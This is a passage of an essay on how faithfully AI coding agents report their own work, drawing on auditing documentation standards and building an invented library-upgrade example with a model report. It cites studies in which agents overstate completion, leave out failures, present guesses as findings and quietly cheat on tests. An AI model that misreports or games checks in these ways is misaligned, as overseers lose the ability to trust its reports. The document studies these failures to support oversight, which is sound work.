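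Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested more directly whether agents report their plans instead of their actions. In 2,327 sessions, they compared the types of action in the agent's stated plan, its log and its report. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation results from the way they measured it, because a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order. But many reports resembled plans that the agents had abandoned, and the method did not make that inevitable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

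### Checks described as wider than they were

The most common failure is to do real work and then overstate what it achieved, which agents did in 235 (69%) of the 339 admitted claims that Yang and colleagues classified. In 110 the agent described work as complete when a required part was missing. In 71 it promised behaviour that failed under some condition, and in 56 it treated a limited step or check as proof that the whole thing worked.

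In one case, a user's program hung whenever it started with a certain plugin. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it alone, with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to connect to. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the program should now start normally. The program hung again when the user tried it. The agent reported its test truthfully, but the test did not cover starting the user's program with the plugin.

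Other agents described the wrong version or destination. One reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on the live system, but the healthy result came from an older version and the new one had not started. Another merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different place from the one the pull request used. These errors resemble KPMG's test of a client's access to its assets, which covered the wrong date. In each case someone did a real check on the wrong thing, and a reader can discover this only if the record names exactly what they checked.

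*AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build, improve or edit other agents. For the building and improving tasks, the researchers compared each final report with the logged actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agent had received during development. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it. They found nine such reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. In four of the six from the building tasks, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified it, although the code, or the part in question, had never run in its final form. One of these agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that its final program had produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

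By contrast, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer with limited time should check claims of success first. For the editing tasks, the researchers looked at what the edited agents said about their own actions while running and found a contradiction in 13 of 33 runs. A run counted if any of its test cases contained a contradiction, so the rate per statement would be lower.

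### Failures and shortcuts left out

An accurate report can still leave out what the reader most needs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, across 5,115 sessions, reports referred to an average of 9% of the agent's actions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Omitting actions is not necessarily a fault, because a reader doesn't need to know about every file the agent opened.

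*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reader can learn the important facts about a task from an agent's reports. The researchers gave agents 37 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in public software. At four points in each task, they extracted facts from the complete record, such as failed attempts, risks, decisions and progress, and wrote a question about each fact they sampled. A language model answering these questions scored 52% from the agent's reports, 74% from everything displayed in the terminal (the text window in which the agent works) and 93% from the complete record. The agents scored 94% when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of the missing facts if someone had known to ask.

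The gap remained in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the fault. In those tasks, the end-of-task reports supported 57% of the answers, while the complete record supported 92%. Because many of the questions may have concerned details that no supervisor needs, Xu and colleagues asked two language models to pick out the questions relevant to supervision. The gap was still 36 percentage points on the questions that both models selected. It would be better to know which questions human supervisors consider relevant.

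One omission was serious. An agent working on Django, a widely used system for building websites, realised that its change could cause a fault with certain custom user accounts, but its reports did not explain this. If a user changed their password and then visited the site on another device, the site could return a server error instead of logging them out. A known fault in a completed repair seems closely equivalent to the contrary information that an auditor must keep on file. In another task, the agent did not report that an earlier check had failed.

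Agents often mentioned a problem without explaining it. Two human annotators studied a sample of the facts that the model could not recover from the reports. They estimated that agents had mentioned 55% to 59% of these facts without enough detail to answer the question, and had not mentioned 34% to 42% at all. In a further experiment, adding a bare mention of a fact to a report made no detectable difference to scores. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by 19 points compared with the bare mention, although the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose the evidence. Rewriting reports at the same length with access to the complete record raised scores by about 8 points, so the original reports could have included more useful facts without being longer.

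Evidence on undisclosed shortcuts is much thinner. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes from his own experience that AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or hard to check with a program. On very difficult tasks that run for a long time, he finds that agents commonly cheat, for example by satisfying a test without solving the problem it was meant to measure, and do not make this clear in their output. He adds that other agents that continue the project often fail to flag the cheating too, which he thinks is partly because misleading write-ups have convinced them.

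These are one person's observations and give no rate. But they come from harder tasks than most in the studies above, and on such tasks a delegator is less able to check the result and depends more on the report. An AI company employee who commented on the post objected to its emphasis but said he was not disputing any particular claim.

### Conclusions without enough evidence

Agents also present possible causes as known ones, as they did in 25 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified. One agent was investigating why a program produced no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that a component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component carried no audio and that this caused the silence. It then wrote a replacement that compiled, which shows only that the new code was valid. Someone reading the final report could not have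 known that the diagnosis began as a guess.

Most of the value of research lies in its conclusions, which no set of tests can confirm. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

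The authors had spent a long time on the same questions, so they could tell that the agents had not answered them. An experienced reader new to the project might have found the rejection harder to justify. A grade for the result does not show whether the agent described its experiments accurately, since weak research can have a complete and honest record. Nor does it show whether the agent considered a better approach and dropped it, which someone would have to look for in the transcript. The study is therefore good evidence, though only for two papers, that engineering success does not establish a research conclusion. It provides less evidence about the accuracy of agent reports.

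### Whether newer models report more accurately

Developers recorded the SWE-chat sessions between January and April 2026, so the 37% rate describes models available by then. AI companies have since published better results. In one Anthropic test, a model must summarise a coding run from a transcript that contains failures a user might miss. Claude Fable 5 had a dishonest summary rate of 4.6%, according to Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the model's system card, where Anthropic published its test results. The rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 65.2%.

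This is a large improvement, and it concerns omissions that a reader cannot detect from the report. The rates are not comparable with the 37% in SWE-chat, because every transcript in Anthropic's test contains something the model ought to disclose. The test may also be easier than real work, because the model is given the whole transcript and only has to summarise it, whereas an agent at the end of a long task may have lost track of an early failure. Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, likewise read an earlier Anthropic system card as showing better honesty, especially in work by agents. He also noted that the model had become somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and thought Anthropic had probably removed some of the training for resisting them because that training encouraged dishonesty.

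OpenAI also reports progress, but on a broader measure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned behaviour also includes actions such as exceeding the permissions a user has given, so false reports may not have fallen by the same proportion. OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers or acts, which may make some failures harder to detect.

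The evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, developers' complaints of all kinds fell relative to the number of messages, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. Misreporting could have become rarer and still grown as a share if other problems declined faster. The growth in share was not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed code-editor and terminal sessions separately. Terminal sessions, where misreporting is more common, became more numerous over the period, which may explain some of the increase.

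### Evidence that products attach to reports

Some products already give the reader evidence beyond the agent's own report. Yang and colleagues note that cloud-based coding agents from GitHub and OpenAI deliver their work as code changes or pull requests, so a reviewer can see what the agent changed. In its prompting guidance, OpenAI also asks agents to report the commands they ran and the results. Two tools that Tang and colleagues used for their data preserve the session itself. SpecStory exports conversations with agents as timestamped files that developers can store with the project, and Entire logs sessions in the terminal.

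A code change is good evidence that the agent edited something, but it does not show what happened when the agent tested the change. A saved session usually does, but it takes much more reading. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the terminal text that raised the score from 52% to 74% was about four times as long as the reports. That score also depends on someone reading all of the text, which a language model will do but a busy developer may not.

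Attaching command output to agents' reports would not by itself have prevented the most common failures, because in many of them the agent had run a real command and concluded more than its output supported. One agent ran Biome, a program that looks for errors in code, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". Yang and colleagues argue that showing this line beside the claim would have exposed the problem, because Biome can print it even when it has found errors. A reader who knows Biome would have noticed this, but one who doesn't would probably have taken the line as confirmation.

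Software can do some of this checking if it has the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that uses their list of typical failures to check each claim against the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when they gave it the report and the log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

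## What would an agent's report have to contain to pass the test?

In an invented example, a company has 1,240 scripts, short programs that move its data and produce its reports. All of them use Gridlib, a software library for handling tables. A manager asks an agent whether upgrading Gridlib from version 4.2 to version 5.0 will break any of them. The agent runs 180 scripts with the new version, and three fail and then pass on a second run. It tries to run another 60 but lacks the credentials, such as passwords, that they need. It checks the remaining 1,000 only by searching their text for the names of functions that version 5.0 removes. The agent reports, "All 1,240 scripts are compatible."

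The sentence could turn out to be true, since nothing the agent found proves that any script will break. It still fails the experienced-reviewer test, which extends the audit rule to any delegated work. A record passes if a competent practitioner who took no part in the work could understand from the record alone what was done, who did it and what evidence there is. A software engineer who read only this sentence would probably assume that the agent had run every script.

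*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) comes closest to drawing the analogy with auditing. It adapts the questions that accountants ask before they agree to check someone else's statement. On this approach, a claim about an agent is auditable only if it comes with a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, obtainable records with named writers, and a rule for deciding. The paper leaves out sampling, which matters a great deal for the scripts, so the comparisons with audit sampling are a further inference.

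### Purpose, and the meaning of "compatible"

The PCAOB's standard requires a working paper to make its purpose clear. Here the purpose is to find out whether any script will stop working, or give different results, after the upgrade. The agent's sentence omits this, so "compatible" could mean that a script starts, that it finishes without an error, or that it produces the same output as before.

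In the example, the agent counted a script as passing if it finished without an error message, and did not compare the output with the script's output under version 4.2. A payroll script that finished normally but printed the wrong total would have passed. The report therefore has to define a pass, and the agent should set that definition before it starts so that it can't narrow it to fit the results. The British standard on audit sampling, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), similarly expects the auditor to understand clearly what counts as an error in a given test.

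### Nature, timing and extent

The agent's sentence combines two procedures and one failed attempt. Running a script is fairly direct evidence that it works, while a text search is much weaker evidence. Suppose the library's release notes list 14 removed functions and the agent searched for those names. The search would miss a script that assembles a function name while it runs, or one that reaches Gridlib through another library. It would also miss functions that keep their names but behave differently in version 5.0.

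The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns auditors of the same problem with AI tools, which may cover a whole population but give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing. It leaves auditors to judge how much weight the output deserves. A reader of the agent's report can make that judgement only if the report describes the search, including the names the agent searched for.

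For software, timing is mostly a matter of versions. If a colleague edits 30 scripts the next morning, the results no longer cover those 30. The report should give the date, the exact versions of the library and the programming language, and the revision of the scripts (the identifier a version-control system gives to one saved state of the files). Yang and colleagues recommend that any claim of completion include the revision it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified.

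Like an auditor, an agent should write its record as it works, for example by adding an entry to a file after each procedure. Agents that resume long tasks already rely on progress notes. Yang and colleagues advise keeping established outcomes, with their evidence, separate from pending checks. Otherwise, the agent could easily report a planned run of the 60 scripts as completed.

To judge the extent of the work, readers need to know where the figure of 1,240 came from. If it is the number of script files in the company's shared repository, for example, it leaves out scripts on employees' own computers. Auditors who use sampling have to obtain evidence that the population is complete, and an agent's report should at least name the source of its list.

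The report must then explain how the agent chose what to run. In the example, it tried the 240 scripts that the company's scheduler runs every working day, because a failure there would do harm soonest. The report can identify these scripts in one line, such as "all scripts in the daily schedule, schedule file of 5 October". Another engineer could rebuild the list from that line, much as an inspector can find all checks over $10,000 in a named journal. The agent should also attach the names of the 180 scripts that ran and the 60 that did not, since the schedule doesn't show this.

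This was a sensible choice, but it was not a sample of the whole collection. Under ISA 530, every item in the population must have some chance of selection, and results from one subgroup (a stratum) support conclusions only about that subgroup. The 180 scripts are evidence only about daily scripts that need no special credentials. The 60 daily scripts that do need credentials probably connect to outside databases, and the other 1,000 run less often and may be older.

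A random sample would have been better evidence about the whole, but it could not have justified the word "all". If 20 of the 1,240 scripts were broken, a random sample of 180 would contain none of them about 4% of the time. So 180 clean results from a random sample would be good evidence that fewer than about 20 scripts are broken, but would be little help in telling whether the number is zero or five.

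### Results by method

The report should give the results of each procedure separately. With version 5.0, 177 scripts passed at the first attempt, three failed before passing, and 60 did not run. The search found no removed function in the other 1,000. The report should show that these figures add up to 1,240. The PCAOB requires audit documentation to demonstrate that a company's accounting records agree or reconcile with its financial statements. A similar reconciliation for the scripts takes one line and would reveal any that the agent had left out.

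*AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents from retained evidence, accounts for unresolved results by giving a range of pass rates. If *n*₊ is the number of established passes, *n*? the number of unresolved cases and *N* the total, the range runs from *n*₊/*N* to (*n*₊ + *n*?)/*N*. Adapted to the scripts, with only the 177 clean passes counted as established, the range is 177/1,240 to 1,240/1,240, or 14% to 100%. These are the lowest and highest pass rates that the labels allow, not a confidence interval.

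A range that wide will not help the manager decide about the upgrade, and it lumps together the 1,000 searched scripts and the 60 that nobody tested at all. Separate counts for each method are more useful, but the range is a good corrective to a report whose only figure is 100%.

### Failures that went away

The three failures are contrary information, and leaving them out is the most serious defect in the agent's sentence. They still count as evidence even if a second run passes. A slow network may have caused them, in which case the upgrade is irrelevant. But version 5.0 might make a script fail occasionally, for example because two parts of it now run at the same time and sometimes collide.

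ISA 530 allows auditors to treat an error in a sample as an anomaly, meaning that it does not represent the rest of the population, only in "extremely rare circumstances". They must carry out additional procedures to reach a high degree of certainty about this. One more run is an additional procedure but a weak one, because a script that fails half the time will pass a second run half the time. The agent could instead run each of the three scripts 20 times under both versions. Similar failure rates under both would suggest that the upgrade did not cause the failures. Even 20 runs can miss a rare fault, since a script that fails 5% of the time will pass 20 runs in a row about 36% of the time.

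The agent should also look for a common cause. ISA 530 suggests that auditors who find errors with a shared feature may identify every item with that feature and test those items too. If all three scripts call the same Gridlib function, the agent can search for that function in the other 1,237.

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives an illustrative example in which an audit team follows up accounting entries that an AI tool has marked as unusual. The amounts turn out to be correct, but the team realises that similar entries, which the tool had not selected, might be the risky ones. It investigates and finds that someone recorded their descriptions wrongly. The team documents why it concluded that none of the entries was fraudulent and why it believes the problem with descriptions goes no further. An agent that dismisses three failures should likewise explain why it dismissed them and why it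 believes the problem goes no further. If it has not investigated the cause, it should report that.

### Work that the agent could not do

The 60 scripts without credentials need their own entry. Under ISA 530, an auditor who cannot apply the planned test or a suitable alternative to a selected item, perhaps because the paperwork is lost, must treat the item as an error. The auditor may choose a replacement only if the test does not apply to the item, as when a check selected for a test of payment approval turns out to have been properly voided. By the same logic, the agent could replace a script that the company had retired, but it could not replace 60 difficult scripts with easy ones and report 240 passes.

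In a report on software, the 60 scripts should count as untested rather than as failures, because a missing password is no evidence that the upgrade breaks anything. Any statement that scripts are compatible should exclude them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a design for checking agents' behaviour against written criteria, makes a similar distinction. If the checker runs out of budget before it can decide, it records the criterion as unmet and adds a marker that evidence is missing, so the reader can tell an unproven success from a proven failure.

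The entry should also explain what stopped the agent. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) scores coding agents' closing reports partly on this. A report gets credit only if it names the condition that blocked the work and cites evidence of that condition from the same run. "Some scripts could not be verified" would fail because it includes neither. "60 scripts stopped with the error 'access denied' from the finance database" would probably pass, and the manager could also see from it what to fix. The scoring does not establish that the rest of the report is correct.

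### A conclusion no wider than its evidence

For a criterion that contains "all", "every" or "none", *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* accepts a positive verdict only if the evidence covers the entire set. The agent's conclusion fails this check. Under Zhao's approach, a claim about many actions can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. The claim about 1,240 scripts would be undecidable under the agent's definition of a pass. An undecidable verdict should specify what records are missing, which here would include test runs for 1,060 scripts.

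Narrowing a claim often changes what it seemed to promise. In Zhao's example, also invented, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and it allows one person to approve a batch in advance. A customer might find this much less reassuring. The manager might also be less reassured to learn that "all 1,240" means 180 runs and a text search, but she needs to know this before she installs the upgrade.

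A correct conclusion doesn't guarantee a correct account of the evidence either. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents delivered 122 labels, all of them correct, yet 16 responses misreported facts and another 11 went beyond the authorised scope. Someone who checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong. Likewise, if all the scripts work after the upgrade, the manager still won't know whether the report is accurate.

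The last step is to link each conclusion to its evidence. The PCAOB expects documentation to be organised to provide a clear link to the significant findings. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* does this with receipts, which connect each verdict and its rationale to specific evidence and its location. A separate model call then checks whether the evidence supports the claim, without seeing the rest of the investigation.

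*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), a paper on agents that check whether disabled people can use a website, recommends separating the observation from the requirement and from the model's interpretation. In the search, the observation is that 14 names do not appear in 1,000 files, the requirement is that the scripts work with version 5.0, and the interpretation is that they probably do. The agent reported the interpretation as if it were the observation. The paper also recommends recording failed operations and where the agent stopped, though it leaves open whether its own logs would let a professional check a finding efficiently.

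### Who did the work

A name and a date are usually enough to show which employee did a piece of work, but the entry for an agent has to identify the combination of model, instructions, settings and tools used, along with the people who assigned the work and received the results.

Suppose the main agent in the example gave parts of its task to two sub-agents, one that ran scripts and one that searched text. The search sub-agent reported that none of the 14 names appeared in 1,000 files, and the main agent reported this as 1,000 compatible scripts. The FRC warns that in agentic systems, a model that combines the outputs of other components may invent conclusions and attribute them to those components. It adds that information can also become distorted as it passes between components that each work properly. A reviewer can find where the claim changed only if the record preserves what each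 sub-agent returned.

Under PCAOB rules, other firms or offices that work on part of an audit must meet the same documentation requirements as the main auditor and pass on findings that contradict the final conclusions. This is a good model for sub-agents, which should likewise return their exceptions and unfinished work as well as their answers.

The record also needs the tools and settings. To check that a company is using the agent it documented, Zhao would compare identifiers for the model, the versions of its tool descriptions and controls such as an approval step. In the example, if the tool that runs scripts stops each one after 60 seconds, that limit might explain all three failures, but a reader who knew only the model's name would not know about it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) offers a little evidence that people who use such records want this information. It found that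 practitioners who received findings from agent-assisted audits of AI systems needed to know about coverage, reproducibility and the agents themselves, but it interviewed only four of them.

A model's name is a poor substitute for a person's name. A developer may update a model without changing its public name. The FRC anticipates tools that change continuously and have no identifiable version numbers, and expects firms to document how they make sure such a tool remains suitable. Many copies of one model can also work at once with different instructions, and a single system may use the same model to plan the work, carry it out and criticise the result. "Performed by Model Q, reviewed by Model Q" could describe an agent that approved its own work in passing, or a review by a separate run with fresh instructions and no access to the first run's reasoning. The report would have to include a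 run identifier and the instructions for the reader to know which happened.

An inspector can ask a named employee what happened, and can look up that person's training and experience. Someone who starts a new session with the same model gets a system with no record of the first run. Reloading the saved session is better, but the answers are still new text based on that session and cannot add observations missing from it. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by then.

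A person can also be responsible for the work, which a model cannot be in any ordinary sense. In auditing, the office that issues the auditor's report is responsible for the documentation even when others did part of the work. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) similarly calls an assessment of mathematics human-accountable if an identifiable reviewer takes responsibility for the final judgement and has checked the mathematics deeply enough to make it. Its labels distinguish reports a person wrote alone, reports a person wrote with AI assistance, and AI-led analyses a person checked and adopted. Readers cannot infer how a report was produced from the absence of a disclosure.

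In the example, the manager who delegated the task and decides on the upgrade remains accountable for that decision. The company may also hold the engineer who configured the agent responsible for the configuration. The report should name both, but as Zhao points out, such records cannot establish legal liability.

The review entry should be equally specific and should identify the work that the reviewer looked at, as in an audit under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 230* (2025). For example, "T. Lind read the report and the logs of the three failures on 6 October, and did not check the text search" is enough, but "Reviewed by T. Lind" is not. The detail matters because people may approve an agent's draft with little modification, as auditors frequently did with agent-written reports in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* The reviewer should also write the entry at the time of the review. *Comprehension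 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors of AI research give weight to evidence that reviewers understood the work when they approved it, and discount understanding that reviewers gained while preparing for the audit.

### What the FRC asks auditors to put on file

The most detailed official list of this kind comes from the FRC's June 2025 guidance on AI tools in audits. It covers auditors' use of such tools and sets no general standard for agents. The FRC also describes it as non-prescriptive, so firms still have to meet only the auditing and quality-management standards themselves. For a tool that performs audit procedures, the audit file may need to include:

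- a brief explanation of what the tool does and why the team used it
- the version of the tool and of the model
- any configuration or changes by the team, and the data or prompts it entered
- why the tool was appropriate, including how the team made sure that the input data was complete and accurate
- evidence that the firm had approved the tool for the engagement
- how the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work

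The firm can keep much of the rest centrally, such as records of how it developed and tested the tool. The more widely the firm uses a tool, the more of the tool's documentation it can keep there. If the firm's software allows only the latest approved version, even the version number can stay out of the file.

This is a sensible way to avoid copying the same pages into hundreds of files, and it would suit agents. A company that uses one standard agent could describe the agent's tools and settings once and refer to that description by version in each report. Each report would need that reference, just as the PCAOB requires an audit file to refer to the central repository where a firm keeps matters such as staff training. Matters specific to one engagement belong in that engagement's file, and the manager's instructions and the choice of scripts belong in the agent's report for the same reason.

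In a worked example from the FRC's March 2026 guidance, an auditor wants to test contracts in which the client is more likely to have recorded revenue wrongly. A language model extracts passages that may indicate risk, such as refund terms, and evaluates those that need interpretation. Another component calculates a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold. The audit file records that the team used the tool, why it was appropriate, which contracts the tool selected, which risk indicators those contracts showed and what tests the auditor then performed. The firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally.

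An experienced auditor could use such a file to follow the tests on the selected contracts, but would find it harder to learn why the tool left a particular contract out. This is because the example does not mention keeping scores for contracts below the threshold, and no person routinely reviews the classification of each contract. A report on the scripts would have the same gap if it listed the 180 that ran and omitted the other 1,060. An agent can attach the complete list with almost no extra effort.

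The example is clearer about the difference between screening and testing. The tool chooses contracts, and a person then tests them. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, stresses in the accountancy body's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that an auditor cannot assume the checking is finished once the tool has run. The agent in the invented example made this mistake when it screened 1,000 scripts with a text search and reported the result as a test.

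### Which runs belong in the record

Two allowances in the FRC's 2025 guidance could weaken an agent's report if copied carelessly. One lets a team that has run a tool several times use its professional judgement to decide whether to document the key aspects of each run or only of the last.

Often this is harmless. If an auditor loads last year's ledger by mistake and then runs the tool on the right one, nobody needs a full account of the first run. ISA 230 lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and incorrect documents. It becomes a problem when the result determines which run is last. Suppose the manager would like to upgrade, and the agent has a 20% chance of answering "compatible" on each run and otherwise answers "cannot confirm". If she runs it up to five times and stops when she gets the answer she wants, she has a 67% chance of getting it, and that run will be the last. A file that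 documented only that run could mislead its reader even if every detail were accurate.

The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests repeated attempts as a way to improve quality. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, a firm can have it attempt a task several times, then have a person or another model choose the best output or combine them. This should help if the selector compares each output with the source material. It is dangerous if the selector favors the most convenient conclusion, and an outsider who sees only the chosen output cannot tell which happened.

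The duty to document contrary information limits the allowance for superseded work. A run that reached a different conclusion from the same inputs is inconsistent with the final answer, even if it is labeled superseded. A reasonable test is whether the person could have given the reason for discarding the run before seeing its result. Having loaded the wrong ledger would pass this test, but "the answer looked too cautious" would fail because it depends on the result.

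An agent's report can be almost as short as the FRC's allowance would make it if it documents the last run in full and gives each earlier run one line, with its time, what changed afterwards, its result and why it was discarded. If someone chose among several outputs, the report should also include how many there were, who chose and by what criterion. The same rule applies to attempts within a run. In the example, a record of only the final attempt at each script would show 180 passes out of 180.

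The other allowance covers AI tools that do not perform audit procedures, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods or a tool that writes first drafts of working papers. The FRC accepts that the file may not need to mention these tools if an experienced auditor can understand the significant matters and the basis for the auditor's report without this information.

This seems right for the chatbot. A drafting tool is more of a problem because it can influence which failures appear in the paper. A team could also request several drafts and keep the one that reads best for the client, and the file would not show that the others existed. The FRC's condition helps somewhat, because an omitted failure that bears on a significant matter would have to be on file regardless of who wrote the draft. But the team applies that condition itself, and a reviewer who does not know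 about the tool has no reason to ask for earlier drafts.

The allowance rarely applies to a delegated task, where the agent does the work instead of assisting with it. The report could leave out a sub-agent that only formatted a table, but it would have to mention one that decided which failures were temporary. The FRC also accepts less documentation when an auditor has checked all of a language model's research against the cited sources. If the manager's staff later ran all 1,240 scripts themselves and compared the outputs, the agent's method would matter much less, because the decision would no longer depend on it.

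### The rewritten report

With some invented details filled in, a report that met the test might read as follows. The file numbers refer to attachments.

> **Gridlib upgrade: check of company scripts**
>
> **Purpose.** The agent checked whether any script in the shared repository will stop working or give different results if the company moves from Gridlib 4.2 to 5.0. Dana Okafor, data manager, delegated the task on 5 October 2026. Her instructions are in file 1.
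>
> **Conclusion.** The agent cannot confirm that all 1,240 scripts are compatible. It ran 180 with version 5.0. Of these, 177 finished without an error at the first attempt, and 3 failed once and then finished (file 3). It has no test result for 60 scripts (file 4). For the other 1,000 it has only a text search, which found no removed function (file 5).
>
> **Scope.** The 1,240 scripts are all the script files in the shared repository at revision 8c41. The agent did not look for scripts stored elsewhere. File 2 lists every script with the procedure and result.
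>
> **Scripts run.** On 5 October, from 14:05 to 16:20, the agent tried all 240 scripts in the daily schedule, using a copy of the company's data. A script passed if it finished without an error message. The agent did not compare outputs with those from version 4.2.
>
> **Failures.** Scripts 0117, 0482 and 0903 each stopped at the 60-second time limit and finished on a second run. The agent did not investigate why and cannot rule out the upgrade as the cause. Twenty runs of each script under both versions would give better evidence.
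>
> **Work not done.** Of the 240 daily scripts, 60 stopped with the error "access denied" because the agent has no credentials for the finance database. It did not search their text either.
>
> **Text search.** The agent searched the remaining 1,000 scripts for the 14 function names that the release notes list as removed. This would not detect functions that keep their names but behave differently, or use of Gridlib through another library.
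>
> **Runs.** The agent performed the whole task once and repeated only the three scripts named above.
>
> **Performers.** Model Q, release 3.1, did the work in standard configuration 12, which Sam Reyes maintains (central record C-12). The main agent (run 7741) planned the work and wrote this report. Sub-agent 7741-a ran the scripts, and sub-agent 7741-b searched the text. Files 3 to 5 include what each returned.
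>
> **Review.** Tomas Lind, software engineer, read this report and file 3 on 6 October. He did not check the text search.

The table sets out the same requirements for any task.

| Requirement | Agent equivalent | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question, and what counts as a pass | "Compatible" with no definition |
| Nature | Each procedure described separately | A text search reported as a test |
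| Timing | Date, versions and revision checked | A result from an older version |
| Extent and selection | Source of the total, how the agent chose items, list of items | A total with no list |
| Results | Counts for each method that add up to the total | One overall success rate |
| Contrary information | Failures, later passes and discarded runs | Only the last attempt |
| Work not done | Items, and what blocked the agent | Untested items counted as passes |
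| Conclusion | A claim limited to what the agent checked | "All" based on a part |
| Links | A file or log entry for each claim | A transcript with no references |
| Who performed it | Model version, instructions, settings, tools, sub-agents and delegator | A model name alone |
| Who reviewed it | Name, date and parts examined | "Reviewed" |

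## Can the record show that the work was really done?

According to the rewritten report on the Gridlib scripts, the agent ran 180 of them and 177 finished on the first attempt. An engineer who took no part in the work could understand this and still doubt that it happened, because the report is the agent's own account and such accounts are often wrong. One answer is to keep the transcript. It could be argued that a complete transcript already meets the experienced-reviewer test, so nobody needs to write a working paper.

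### The case for keeping everything

Software writes the transcript while the agent works, so nothing in it depends on memory. It contains the actual commands and outputs, where an auditor would often write only a description. Recording also takes very little computing time. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe a recorder that saves what passes between an agent and its model or tools. It added 23 microseconds per exchange, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. They tested it on only six recorded failures, with simulated models, but the overhead could be a hundred times larger and still be under 1%.

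Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that results alone can also hide how an agent reached them. An agent that repairs a fault may have understood it, or may have copied the repair from a later version in the project's history. Two agents that fail a task get the same score even if one made a small syntax error and the other deleted an entire branch of the project. These examples come from benchmarks, but a manager who delegates real work has the same problem.

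Outsiders can learn a lot from the record of an agent's work. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the record of a coding run and asked what fault the agent had worked on. The models named it correctly in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. When given only the final code, none of them was correct in more than 17%.

A transcript is still a poor working paper, mainly because it follows the order of events. In the Gridlib transcript, script 0482 might fail at step 61 and pass on its second run at step 204, with nothing to connect the two runs or mark either as important. In Xu and colleagues' study, a model did well with the complete record, but the researchers had supplied the questions. Someone who opens a raw transcript has to think to ask whether any script failed before it passed, and may have hours of reading to do. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to analyze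 logs with a defined goal, which takes much more work than storing them.

Transcripts are also less complete than they look. Kirgis and colleagues would have a transcript include everything the agent received before it started, each step it took, and the final submission with the grading details. But the instructions may be spread across the task, the surrounding software and the model provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Developers often give customers only a summary of the model's chain of thought, or none of it. Some actions also go unlogged. If an agent starts a script that changes 40 files, the transcript may contain only the command and whatever the script printed.

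### The objection that auditors would have to write down everything

Commenters on the PCAOB's 2003 proposal worried about having to produce a record like this by hand. According to the background to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, they feared that auditors would have to document every conversation with management or within the team, and every conclusion, including early ones they later gave up. They expected this to be costly and to add documentation without improving its quality.

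The PCAOB replied that auditors must document procedures but need not document each conversation. They should record an inquiry to management when it is important to a particular procedure. They should record a final conclusion for every procedure, unless it is obvious from the results. They need not record each interim conclusion, because early conclusions may rest on incomplete information or a misunderstanding.

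The complaint about how much work it takes to write records mostly doesn't apply to agents, because software does the recording. The complaint about volume is stronger for agents, but the Board's answer still works fairly well. Messages in which an agent plans its next step or tells a sub-agent to begin are like conversation within an audit team and can stay in the transcript. A command that tests something is a procedure and belongs in the report.

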